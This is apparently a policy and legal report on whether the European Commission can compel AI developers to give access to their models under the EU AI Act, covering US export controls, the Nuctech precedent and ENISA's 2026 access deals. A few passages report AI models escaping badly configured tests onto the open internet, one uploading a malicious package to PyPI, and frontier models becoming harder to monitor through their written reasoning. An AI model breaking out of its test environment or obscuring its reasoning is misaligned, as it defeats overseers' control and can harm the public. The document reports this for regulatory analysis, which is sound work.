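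The AI Act applies to models that providers place on the EU market, so it does not cover a model that its developer has kept out of the EU, and the Intel judgment does not change that. An attack on a French hospital with such a model might well have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and international law might allow the EU to regulate the developer if it should have foreseen that effect. Competition law reaches further than the AI Act because the EU treaties themselves prohibit conduct that distorts competition "within the internal market". The legislators could have based the AI Act's model rules on harmful effects in a similar way, but they based them on supply to the EU market.

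Disputes about American models are therefore likely to concern the scope of the Act more than international law. In the investigation of the OpenAI and Anthropic hacking incidents, for example, lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). Such an exemption would also be a defence against a fine if it covered the model that the Commission wanted to evaluate.

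### Why the Commission can't inspect a laboratory in California

International law distinguishes between applying a rule to conduct abroad and using official powers there. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The Commission can therefore fine a company for what it does in San Francisco, but Commission officials may not enter the company's offices there to seize a server.

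The AI Act's rules on AI models do not let the Commission enter a company's premises, even inside the EU. The Digital Omnibus allows the AI Office to inspect companies' premises when it supervises AI systems, with help from the police if necessary, but only premises "located in the Union". An inspection in Dublin might turn up useful records about a chatbot, but probably not the model's weights if the company keeps them in the United States.

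An access order avoids much of this difficulty because the provider carries it out. The provider opens an account or a connection, and testers in Brussels send requests to a computer in Virginia. The Commission would describe this as an order to a company that does business in Europe, much like its demand that Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, produce data stored in China. The American government might object that foreign officials were in effect searching a computer on its territory. That objection is fairly weak if testers use an API, which already serves customers around the world, and stronger if they want to alter the model's internal state or copy its weights.

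If the provider consented, the Commission could send experts to study the weights in a secure room in California, though it would be wise to ask for the American government's consent as well. Without the provider's consent, the Commission would have to rely on remote access and fines.

### Collecting the money

Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes a Commission decision that orders a company to pay money enforceable in every EU country. The Commission does not have to sue the company first. A national authority checks that the decision is authentic and attaches an enforcement order, and the country's ordinary debt-collection rules then apply. Only the EU's Court can suspend enforcement, according to the passage reproduced in vLex's *Opinion of Advocate General*.

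If the company had a bank account in Ireland, the Commission could ask the Irish authorities to seize the money in it. The Commission might also be able to claim fees that European customers owe the company. If the Commission fines the American parent, a subsidiary's bank account is harder to reach because the subsidiary is a separate company. But the parent's shares in an Irish subsidiary are an asset in Ireland. The Commission can make collection easier by addressing the decision to both companies, if both count as providers. The authorised representative is not liable for the fine merely because it represents the provider, since Article 101 applies only to providers.

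Article 299 has no force outside the EU. The Commission would have to ask an American court for help, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and the model law on foreign money judgments that most American states have adopted excludes fines and other penalties.

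The Commission's leverage over a foreign company depends on what the company owns, earns or hopes to earn in Europe. A large American developer with European offices and thousands of business customers would almost certainly pay a fine once it had lost in court. A small Chinese developer that published its weights online and has no assets in the EU could ignore the fine. The Commission would have five years after the decision became final to collect, and each attempt would restart that period, so the company would risk having to pay if it later opened a European office.

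### How strong is the threat of losing the EU market?

The Commission's power under Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model may worry a company with many European customers much more than a fine. If the company with €20 billion in turnover makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, it earns €4 billion a year there, almost seven times the maximum fine. For any company with turnover above €500 million, a year of EU sales exceeds the maximum fine if the EU accounts for more than 3% of its turnover.

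That comparison somewhat overstates the threat, because a company would lose less in profit than in sales and may be able to move customers from the lost model to another. But a restriction can last for years, and business customers forced to switch suppliers may not come back.

The Commission must also show that the restriction is necessary and appropriate. A refusal to give access does not prove that a model is dangerous. Restricting a model until its provider cooperates seems justified if there is good evidence that the model helps people attack waterworks and the provider prevents the Commission from finding out how well the safeguards work. It would be much harder to justify taking a popular model away from thousands of businesses because its provider offered an API but withheld the source code.

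A ban would also harm European customers. A hospital that relied on the model, for example, might lose it at short notice. The American government might retaliate too. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under its competition rules for large digital companies. A provider may therefore doubt that the Commission would ban its model, which would make the threat of a ban much less effective.

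A provider could also leave the EU market voluntarily to avoid handing over its weights. Leaving would not cancel a fine for an earlier refusal. The Commission could argue that it still needed access to check whether the provider had complied while selling the model, but a court might find it disproportionate to demand the weights of a model no longer sold in the EU. Withdrawal would achieve little if the provider had already published the weights.

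The threat of withdrawal is weakest for a model that its developer has never offered in the EU, because the developer has no European sales of that model to lose. The Act's model rules also don't apply to such a model, so the Commission can't order access to it.

### Could the Commission put pressure on a company's other models?

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot model in Europe and offers a more dangerous model only to a few American partners. The Commission might want to threaten restrictions on the chatbot in Europe until the developer gives access to the other model.

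If the restricted version and the chatbot came from the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model already on the EU market. It could order access to the restricted version and fine the developer for refusing. It could also restrict the whole model, including the chatbot, if the risk justified it. The Intel judgment might help the Commission argue that a company should not escape the rules by dividing its conduct into parts, although that case concerned competition law and did not define what counts as one AI model.

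If the restricted model came from a separate training run and has never been on the EU market, the pressure would very probably be unlawful. The developer has no duty to open that model, so refusing is not a breach. A restriction on the chatbot must address a problem with the chatbot. If the Commission's real aim was to obtain something the Act does not let it demand, the developer could ask the EU's courts to annul the restriction as a misuse of powers. It could also argue that the restriction was disproportionate, since removing a harmless chatbot from Europe would not make the other model any safer.

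The Commission can lawfully learn some things about the separate model. If the developer uses it to filter the chatbot's answers, officials can ask how well the filter works and may be able to test it as part of the chatbot's safeguards. If both models are stored on the same servers, officials may also learn how the developer protects the separate model's weights by asking how it protects the chatbot's. They could not use these questions to find out how well the separate model can hack, unless that ability affected the chatbot's risks.

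The Commission also has some freedom to decide which companies to investigate first. It could examine an uncooperative developer's public models more closely than a rival's, as long as it had proper grounds for each request. The developer might then offer access to the restricted model to improve relations, and a court would find it hard to establish that the Commission had intended this.

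## What happens if another government forbids the access?

A developer may be willing to let the Commission test its model, but its own government may forbid it. The United States showed in June 2026 that it was prepared to issue such a ban when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two most advanced models for more than two weeks. The AI Act has no exception for foreign bans. EU judges have rejected a company's argument that Chinese law barred access to its data stored in China, but the company had offered little proof of this. An American developer with a written order from the US government would have a better argument.

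### The US order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

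In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. The company believed that someone had shown the government a way around Fable 5's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, it said the method had found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

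The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence for certain transactions. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but this one required a licence for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against people in every country, whatever they want the model for.

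The most important part of the June letter for the EU is its treatment of remote access, under which testers in Brussels would need an American licence before sending their first request to a model through an API. They would not need one under the Commerce Department's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which advised that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export, as long as no source code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power yet.

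The order's legality is therefore open to doubt. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike it down, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

On 26 June a second letter lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at a listed American utility could therefore use Mythos 5, but an engineer at a utility in France could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable. A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for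 both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). On 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide.

According to DW, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The EU's planned Blueprint is to include contingency measures for another such cut-off.

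### How much say does Washington have over new models?

Anthropic may not have been entirely free to share Mythos with Europeans even before the order. On 28 May, Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that any final decision on EU access would probably require approval. No export control covered Anthropic's models at the time, so any US government veto would have been informal.

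On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) nonetheless describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

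A government can also limit access without a formal order. On the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request and called this a short-term step.

A US government request may be very hard for an American company to refuse, but it is not a legal ban. If US officials merely asked OpenAI to withhold a model from Europeans for a month, OpenAI could not tell the European Commission that American law forbade access. OpenAI would be complying by choice and would risk an EU fine.

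### Two orders at once

The June order did not clash with an EU access decision, because the Commission's powers did not begin until 2 August. But suppose that in 2027 the Commission orders an American developer to open a new model to three European experts within 30 days, and a week later the Commerce Department requires a licence for all foreign access to the model.

If the developer opens the connection without a licence, it breaks American export law. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for the individuals responsible, up to 20 years in prison. Refusing the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover. The EU fine could be hundreds of times larger than the American one, but most executives would presumably rather have their company pay it than go to prison themselves.

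The developer may be able to avoid this choice. It could apply for a licence covering the three experts and ask the Commission for more time. The US government exempted a list of organisations two weeks after the June order, so an application would have some chance. The Commission could perhaps appoint American citizens to run the tests in the United States, since the June order restricted only foreigners. Even then, a detailed report on how the model breaks into computers might need its own licence before the testers could send it to Brussels.

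The Code of Practice lets companies redact their Model Reports where national security laws require it. Article 92 contains no similar rule for access, so the developer would have to base its defence on the general principles of EU law.

### What did the judges decide in Nuctech?

The nearest EU precedent concerns Nuctech, the Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024 the Commission inspected Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers subsidies from non-EU governments that distort competition in the EU. Inspectors asked for the mailboxes of several employees, all Chinese citizens. The subsidiaries replied that the emails were on their parent company's servers in China and that handing them over could break Chinese laws on data security and state secrets. They asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspection decision and the requests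 until it had ruled on their legality.

In August 2024, the president of the EU General Court rejected Nuctech's application in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024). He held that the Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU to find out whether they have broken EU law. Otherwise, companies could defeat an investigation by storing their data abroad. He also held that EU law, not Chinese law, determines whether a Commission decision is valid. Nuctech had chosen to do business in the EU, so it could not in principle use another country's rules to resist EU law.

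However, much of the order concerns the weakness of the subsidiaries' evidence. They did not explain why they could not open the mailboxes from their own offices. They did not show that the emails contained state secrets or that anyone had asked the Chinese authorities for permission. They also proposed no other way of supplying the information. DLA Piper (2024) notes that the ruling is only preliminary but considers it strong support for the Commission.

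The Court of Justice dismissed Nuctech's appeal (C-720/24 P(R)) in March 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*, the Court found that Nuctech had not proved that it faced serious and irreparable harm, so it did not examine the other grounds. The statements about data held abroad therefore remain one judge's provisional view, which the higher court has neither confirmed nor rejected.

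The court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. VBB, Nuctech's own law firm, reports in *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) that there were 21 mailboxes and that the judges had to consider whether the subsidiaries could be said to have access to them. Nuctech told the court that it had handed over information "under duress", according to Crofts's *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid* (2026). The case was still pending after the hearing, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*, and there appears to have been no judgment since.

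A month after the hearing, China's Ministry of Justice forbade any organisation or individual to carry out or assist with the EU's cross-border investigation of Nuctech. In August it issued a similar ban concerning the online retailer JD.com, according to China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026). Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) argues that Chinese companies can now show European judges an official prohibition instead of just describing Chinese law.

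That is true of future requests, but the ban should do little for Nuctech's existing case. EU courts judge a decision on the facts at the time the Commission adopted it, and the Commission ordered this inspection two years before the ban. The ban could matter more to a Chinese AI developer. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026) points out that the ban isn't limited to particular people or territory, and sees it as aimed mainly at third parties whose help the Commission needs. In an AI case, those might include the cloud company that hosts a model.

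### How far does Nuctech apply to AI models?

In *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies*, Batchelor, Junck and colleagues (2024) expect the ruling to affect other areas of EU enforcement. The ruling's basic argument fits the AI Act well. A developer that sells a model in Europe has chosen to accept EU rules, and it should not be able to escape an evaluation by keeping the model in Virginia.

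The Commission's position would be easier than in Nuctech in one respect. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets inspectors demand information "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", so the parties in Nuctech argued about what the subsidiaries could access. Article 92 of the AI Act requires the provider to give access to its own model. The same dispute would arise only if the Commission addressed its decision to an Irish subsidiary whose staff could not access the weights.

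The developer would have better arguments on other points. The president stressed that Nuctech's employees used the mailboxes for their daily work in Europe, which is not true of weights that have never left the United States. A leak of weights would also do far more damage than a leak of 21 mailboxes, so a judge balancing the two sides' interests might reach a different result. API access is much closer to the Nuctech facts, because European customers already use the model through the API. Above all, an American developer in Anthropic's position on 12 June could show the court a specific order that named it.

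The Commission would also have weaker tools than it had against Nuctech. Under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, it can decide a case on "the facts available" if a company withholds evidence, which may lead to a worse outcome for the company. It can also impose daily penalties. The AI Act does not let the Commission presume that a model is dangerous just because nobody could test it.

### Would the developer have to pay a fine?

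Article 101 allows a fine only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". A developer that reads an access decision and refuses to obey it acts intentionally in the ordinary sense, whatever its reasons. EU competition law uses the same words, and the courts interpret them strictly. In *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013), the Court of Justice held that a company could be fined even though its lawyers had wrongly told it that its conduct was legal.

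The developer would do better to argue that it had no choice. In *Ladbroke Racing* (C-359/95 P and C-379/95 P, 1997), the Court accepted that the competition rules do not apply to conduct that national law requires of a company. That case concerned French law, and the Court might be less willing to accept this defence for a law from outside the EU. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, American exporters relied on a US law that exempted export cartels from American competition rules. The Court saw no conflict, because the US law allowed such cartels but did not require them. A Commerce Department order that forbade access would create the kind of conflict that the Court did not have to resolve in *Wood Pulp*.

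The Court came closer to this question in *Bank Melli Iran* (C-124/20, 2021). An EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and a German telecoms company had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank under those sanctions. The Court held that national judges must consider whether enforcing the regulation would cause the company disproportionate losses, and that they should also take into account that the company had not applied to the Commission for an exemption.

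On this reasoning, a foreign ban probably would not make a refusal lawful, but it could greatly reduce the fine or make any fine disproportionate. Much would depend on the developer's conduct. A developer that applied for a licence on the day of the ban and offered other tests would have a good case for leniency. If it had ignored the Commission for three months before the American order arrived, it could still be fined for those months, and if it had lobbied for the order, it would have little claim to leniency.

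The Commission can restrict a model under Article 93 whether or not the developer is at fault. If it had good independent evidence that the model was dangerous, it could take the model off the EU market even if the developer had a perfect excuse for refusing the tests.

### Do trade agreements protect source code?

A foreign government might also object that the EU has promised not to make such demands. Article 207 of the EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom bars each side from requiring access to the source code of software owned by the other side's companies. Article 8.73 of the EU's agreement with Japan contains a similar rule. Governments adopted these clauses mainly to stop countries from demanding a company's code as a condition of entering their market.

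Both agreements have exceptions for courts and competition authorities. The British agreement also has one for regulators that protect the public safety of users online, provided they guard against unauthorised disclosure. An evaluation of whether a chatbot helps people make weapons might fit that exception, but the words "users online" make it less certain that an evaluation of whether a model can attack power stations would. The Japanese agreement has no specific exception for safety regulators, so the EU would have to rely on general exceptions for aims such as public security. The EU's later agreement with New Zealand is clearer because it preserves regulators' right to examine source code to check compliance with the law.

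These clauses would seldom protect a developer from an access decision. They do not mention weights, and access through an API reveals no source code. The British and Japanese agreements also give private companies no rights they can enforce in EU courts, so a developer in London would have to persuade the British government to take up its case. The EU has no such agreement with the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based.

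### Tariffs as pressure

President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google in July 2026. Tariffs make European goods more expensive in America but, unlike an export control, do not forbid OpenAI or Anthropic to open a model to the Commission. Neither company could therefore use the threat as a defence, and the tariffs would not affect the validity of an access decision.

The pressure falls on the Commission, which decides whether to open a case and how much access to request. German carmakers and French winemakers could pay for a dispute over an American company's source code, and their governments would certainly complain to the Commission. The Next Web describes the AI Act powers as another way for Brussels to put pressure on American technology companies, but officials who expect retaliation may be slow to use them. In August 2025 Trump also threatened to restrict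 exports of American chips and other technology to countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. If he restricted exports of AI models, developers would face a legal ban as well as a political threat, and would have a much stronger reason to refuse access.

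## What happened when EU bodies sought access in 2026?

By early December 2026, ENISA had received access to three powerful models from American companies, all by agreement. As far as outsiders know, the Commission had used its new AI Act powers over model providers only to ask questions. Anthropic's most sought-after model reached ENISA shortly after those powers took effect, which suggests the law may have helped. But Anthropic had offered access two months before the Commission could demand it.

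### Europe without Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, most European agencies had no access to it. Ireland's NCSC said it had reviewed the published technical material, but that the model was "currently unavailable for independent testing" (*National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model*). Most of the companies with access were American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

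But Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the first organisations outside the United States to test Anthropic's original Mythos, according to Techzine. The institute is a government body with no legal power to demand a model, so it must have obtained access by agreement.

The Commission had no such power in April either, so it could only talk to Anthropic. It was also doubtful whether the AI Act covered Mythos at all. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that the talks had not produced access. She pointed out that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August. She hoped that the company, which had signed the Code of Practice, would take every precaution before any public release. Anthropic had declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

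It is hard to know how much Europe lost by waiting. According to IAPP, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the same hearing that companies were already using less sophisticated models, which anyone could buy, to find and repair flaws. If so, a few months without Mythos would have handicapped defenders but still left them with useful tools.

### Two offers in May

OpenAI offered access to the Commission and the member states around 11 May, in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments. He promised policymakers, institutions and businesses wider access to "defensive tools", according to the American radio station KFGO. He said the aim was to ensure that Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were properly defended. So OpenAI was mainly offering access for defensive use,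 although the Commission also hoped to learn about the model's risks.

At a press briefing, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while talks with Anthropic were going well but were not far enough along for him to speculate about the result. He also argued that the situation showed the EU had been right to pass the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Yet neither law allowed the Commission to require access at that point.

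OpenAI had a commercial reason to make the offer, because it could present itself as the more helpful supplier while European politicians were criticising its rival. It also knew that the Commission's powers would take effect in less than three months. Both reasons may have influenced the offer, but no public evidence shows how much each mattered.

At the end of May, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access to Mythos for ENISA, after meeting Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up a secure way for the agency to use the model. A source cited in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said that doing this and agreeing on terms were now the priority.

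Europe therefore had to do some of the remaining work itself. A legal order could have settled whether Anthropic had to provide access, but ENISA would still have needed a secure place to use a model that could do serious damage if someone stole an account.

### Did ENISA already have Mythos in July?

Several reports during the summer implied that ENISA already had access. As early as 1 June, Techzine ran the headline *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. Techzine seems to have mistaken an offer of access for working access. An ENISA official said in early June that the agency had no active access, and neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have confirmed any before September.

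The events of June and July also make earlier access unlikely. The American export order stopped foreigners from using Mythos 5 for part of June, and even after the order ended, the model remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine.

On 7 July the Commission presented its Action Plan. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations from an institution relying on negotiated access. On 14 July Anthropic finally appeared before the Parliament's internal market committee. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. He told MEPs that Anthropic welcomed its "constructive conversations" with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's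 EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. That description would be odd if ENISA was already running the model.

The hearing put political but not legal pressure on Anthropic. A parliamentary committee can't force a company to send a particular witness, let alone share a model. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, complained afterwards to Politico that the company "doesn't care about Europe".

On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) describes this as Anthropic keeping a promise it had made three months earlier. September is therefore the best estimate of when ENISA gained access.

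### What did ENISA receive?

The public record names the models but contains few of the terms.

| Model | ENISA's access | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI) | Yes, before GPT-6 Astra | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes, within about a week of its release on 3 September | None |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Yes, confirmed on 10 September | Defensive use only |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | No, as of 10 September | None |
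| Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November | No announcement by early December | None |

ENISA is probably finding out how well Mythos 5 helps defenders, although Regnier's word "testing" makes the work sound like a regulator's evaluation. Techzine reports that Anthropic explicitly limited the agency to defensive use, and Nieuws.nl says the tests concern detecting vulnerabilities. Nobody has announced whether ENISA has used the model on EU institutions' live systems, or whether it may scan systems belonging to hospitals and power companies.

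The technical level of access is also unknown. The two sides spent months negotiating how far ENISA could use the model, which suggests that the restrictions mattered to at least one of them. Nothing in the public statements indicates that ENISA received the weights, the source code or a version without safeguards. ENISA would not normally need them for defensive work, since an API is enough to look for flaws in software.

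In May Regnier had named the AI Office, ENISA and DG CNECT as possible recipients of OpenAI's model. By September the Commission was naming only ENISA, which has the models but no legal power to demand them. The AI Office, which has that power, may never have run Mythos.

The missing version 5.1 shows another weakness of negotiated access: the EU may have to negotiate again for each new version unless it has a promise covering future ones. The offer in May concerned the version of Mythos that existed then. By the time ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a newer version existed, and Anthropic released another two months later.

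### Did the AI Act produce the September agreement?

The argument that legal pressure contributed to ENISA's access rests mostly on timing. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, its detailed rules on access took effect on 10 August, and it sent its first information requests on 24 August. ENISA's access became public on 10 September, 17 days after those requests and less than six weeks after enforcement began.

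The Commission had also warned companies. In a written reply to a Polish MEP in June, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen stated that "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe. A company might well prefer to give a cybersecurity agency limited access on agreed terms rather than wait for an order, under which the Commission would choose the testers, the model version and the depth of access. The possibility of an order under Article 92 can therefore influence a company even if nobody mentions it in the meetings.

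But Anthropic made its offer at the end of May. The parties then took more than three months to agree on the terms and carry them out. The American export order accounts for at most 18 days of that time, though informal pressure from Washington may have lasted longer. A difficult negotiation could plausibly have taken the remaining time with or without a new law.

The result also looks very different from an access decision. If the Act covered the model, the Commission could have demanded access for its own experts to investigate systemic risk. Anthropic instead gave ENISA access for defence only and withheld the newest version, 5.1. According to Techzine, Britain's AI Security Institute did not get that version either. The institute had been among the first to test Mythos, so Anthropic was probably withholding 5.1 more widely, not only from the Europeans it had been arguing with.

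ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, whereas it had waited five months since the announcement of Mythos Preview. The AI Act can't explain the difference, because both companies faced the same law in September. One likely reason is that OpenAI and ENISA had already worked out an arrangement for GPT-5.6-Cyber, so GPT-6 Astra needed less discussion. The companies' attitudes to sharing probably mattered as well.

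Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". Officials tend to use such language whether or not they have made threats, so it proves little. The Next Web points out that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The disclosure would have given the Commission a good reason to investigate, but it came too late to explain an agreement the parties had been negotiating since the spring.

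Negotiation therefore explains the access better than law does. Anthropic may have become more willing to offer access as August approached, and negotiations may have sped up in the last few weeks because the powers took effect, but neither effect is proven. The dates alone are not enough evidence, because they would look much the same if the AI Act had played no part.

### What did the Commission ask for?

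The information requests are the first clear use of the new powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent them to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta has not signed the Code of Practice, so formal requests may be especially important for finding out how it complies.

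Virkkunen explained in October that the requests to providers of the most advanced models covered three subjects, according to Constantin:

- **Security**, including whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.
- **External evaluation**, meaning tests by people outside the company.
- **Monitoring** of how customers use the models.

The answers could help officials decide whether they need to run a model themselves. If a company describes thorough outside tests and supplies the results, officials may have little reason to repeat them. If it can't explain how it keeps a model inside a test environment, the AI Office will have a much better case for an evaluation.

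The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which might suggest that companies could ignore them. "Simple" has roughly that meaning in EU competition law. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can send a "simple request", which a company may decline to answer, or adopt a formal decision, which the company must obey. A company that answers a simple request can still be fined if its answer is incorrect or misleading. The Digital Services Act has a similar two-step system.

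Article 91 of the AI Act contains no such distinction. It obliges the provider or its representative to supply the information requested, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply. If the August letters rely on Article 91, a company that ignores one risks a fine, whatever the letter is called. Virkkunen's reply in June supports this reading because she described requests for information as mandatory once the powers began.

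A company could argue that the Commission chose a familiar term and must have meant it in the usual sense. This argument would better support reducing a fine than refusing to answer, because a letter's heading cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes. The argument would be stronger if the letter itself described the reply as voluntary. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, warns that the request "was not as simple as the title may suggest".

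### From general questions to the hacking incidents

The more specific requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents followed in October. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported them on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting the same day about loss of control, new difficulties in monitoring models, and AI that helps improve itself. There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert.

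By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk, it asked about the summer's incidents, the companies' response to them, and reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If a company can no longer tell from a model's written reasoning what the model is trying to do, its own test results become less reliable, and the case for giving outside testers deeper access grows stronger.

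On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

No Article 92 access decision is publicly known as of early December 2026. The spokesperson's statement is good evidence that the Commission has not adopted one in these two cases. It doesn't entirely rule out a confidential decision about another company, but nothing suggests one exists.

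The Commission may not have reached the stage of evaluating a model. It can evaluate compliance only after formal requests have failed to produce enough information, and it is still assessing the answers to its October and November questions. Documents the companies volunteered earlier probably don't count for this purpose. But an evaluation to investigate systemic risk doesn't require such requests, so the Commission seems to have chosen not to go directly to one.

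If the Commission opened formal investigations, it would still need a separate decision under Article 92 to get access to any model, and it could no longer order new interim measures under the Implementing Regulation. The open letter that Uuk describes also urged the EU to follow up its questions with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

### Can the AI Office handle an evaluation?

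The AI Office may also be short of people. Only about 40 of its staff work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number in the evaluation unit at 36. The two figures may come from different dates or ways of counting.

The unit has more than 30 companies to question and little more than one person for each, and testing models is additional work. An open-source developer with a modest model needs far less attention than OpenAI. But a serious test of whether a model can break into a power station's computer network takes specialists weeks. They have to build a realistic network, run the model many times and check whether it succeeded for the reasons they think.

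Some officials seem to share this concern. In April, Politico reported that people inside the AI Office thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority within the EU's institutions to deal with a major crisis. Staff have an interest in asking for more colleagues, so their view of what the office needs is not independent, but they also know the workload better than outsiders do.

The Commission has since added some help. It appointed the scientific panel on 1 June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), but most members work in academia and serve alongside their other jobs, so they can't replace a permanent testing team. It later appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may reveal problems that its small staff would miss but will also add to their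 workload.

Outside contractors could do more of the practical work. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, including work on cyber offence. That could pay for test methods and some specialist labour, but it is small compared with what the companies spend on their models. The new EU evaluation capacity the Commission plans to support will not begin until 2027. If the Commission orders access this winter, it will have to rely on its existing staff, contractors and whichever panel members are available.

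## Could other EU powers or new legislation compel access-sharing?

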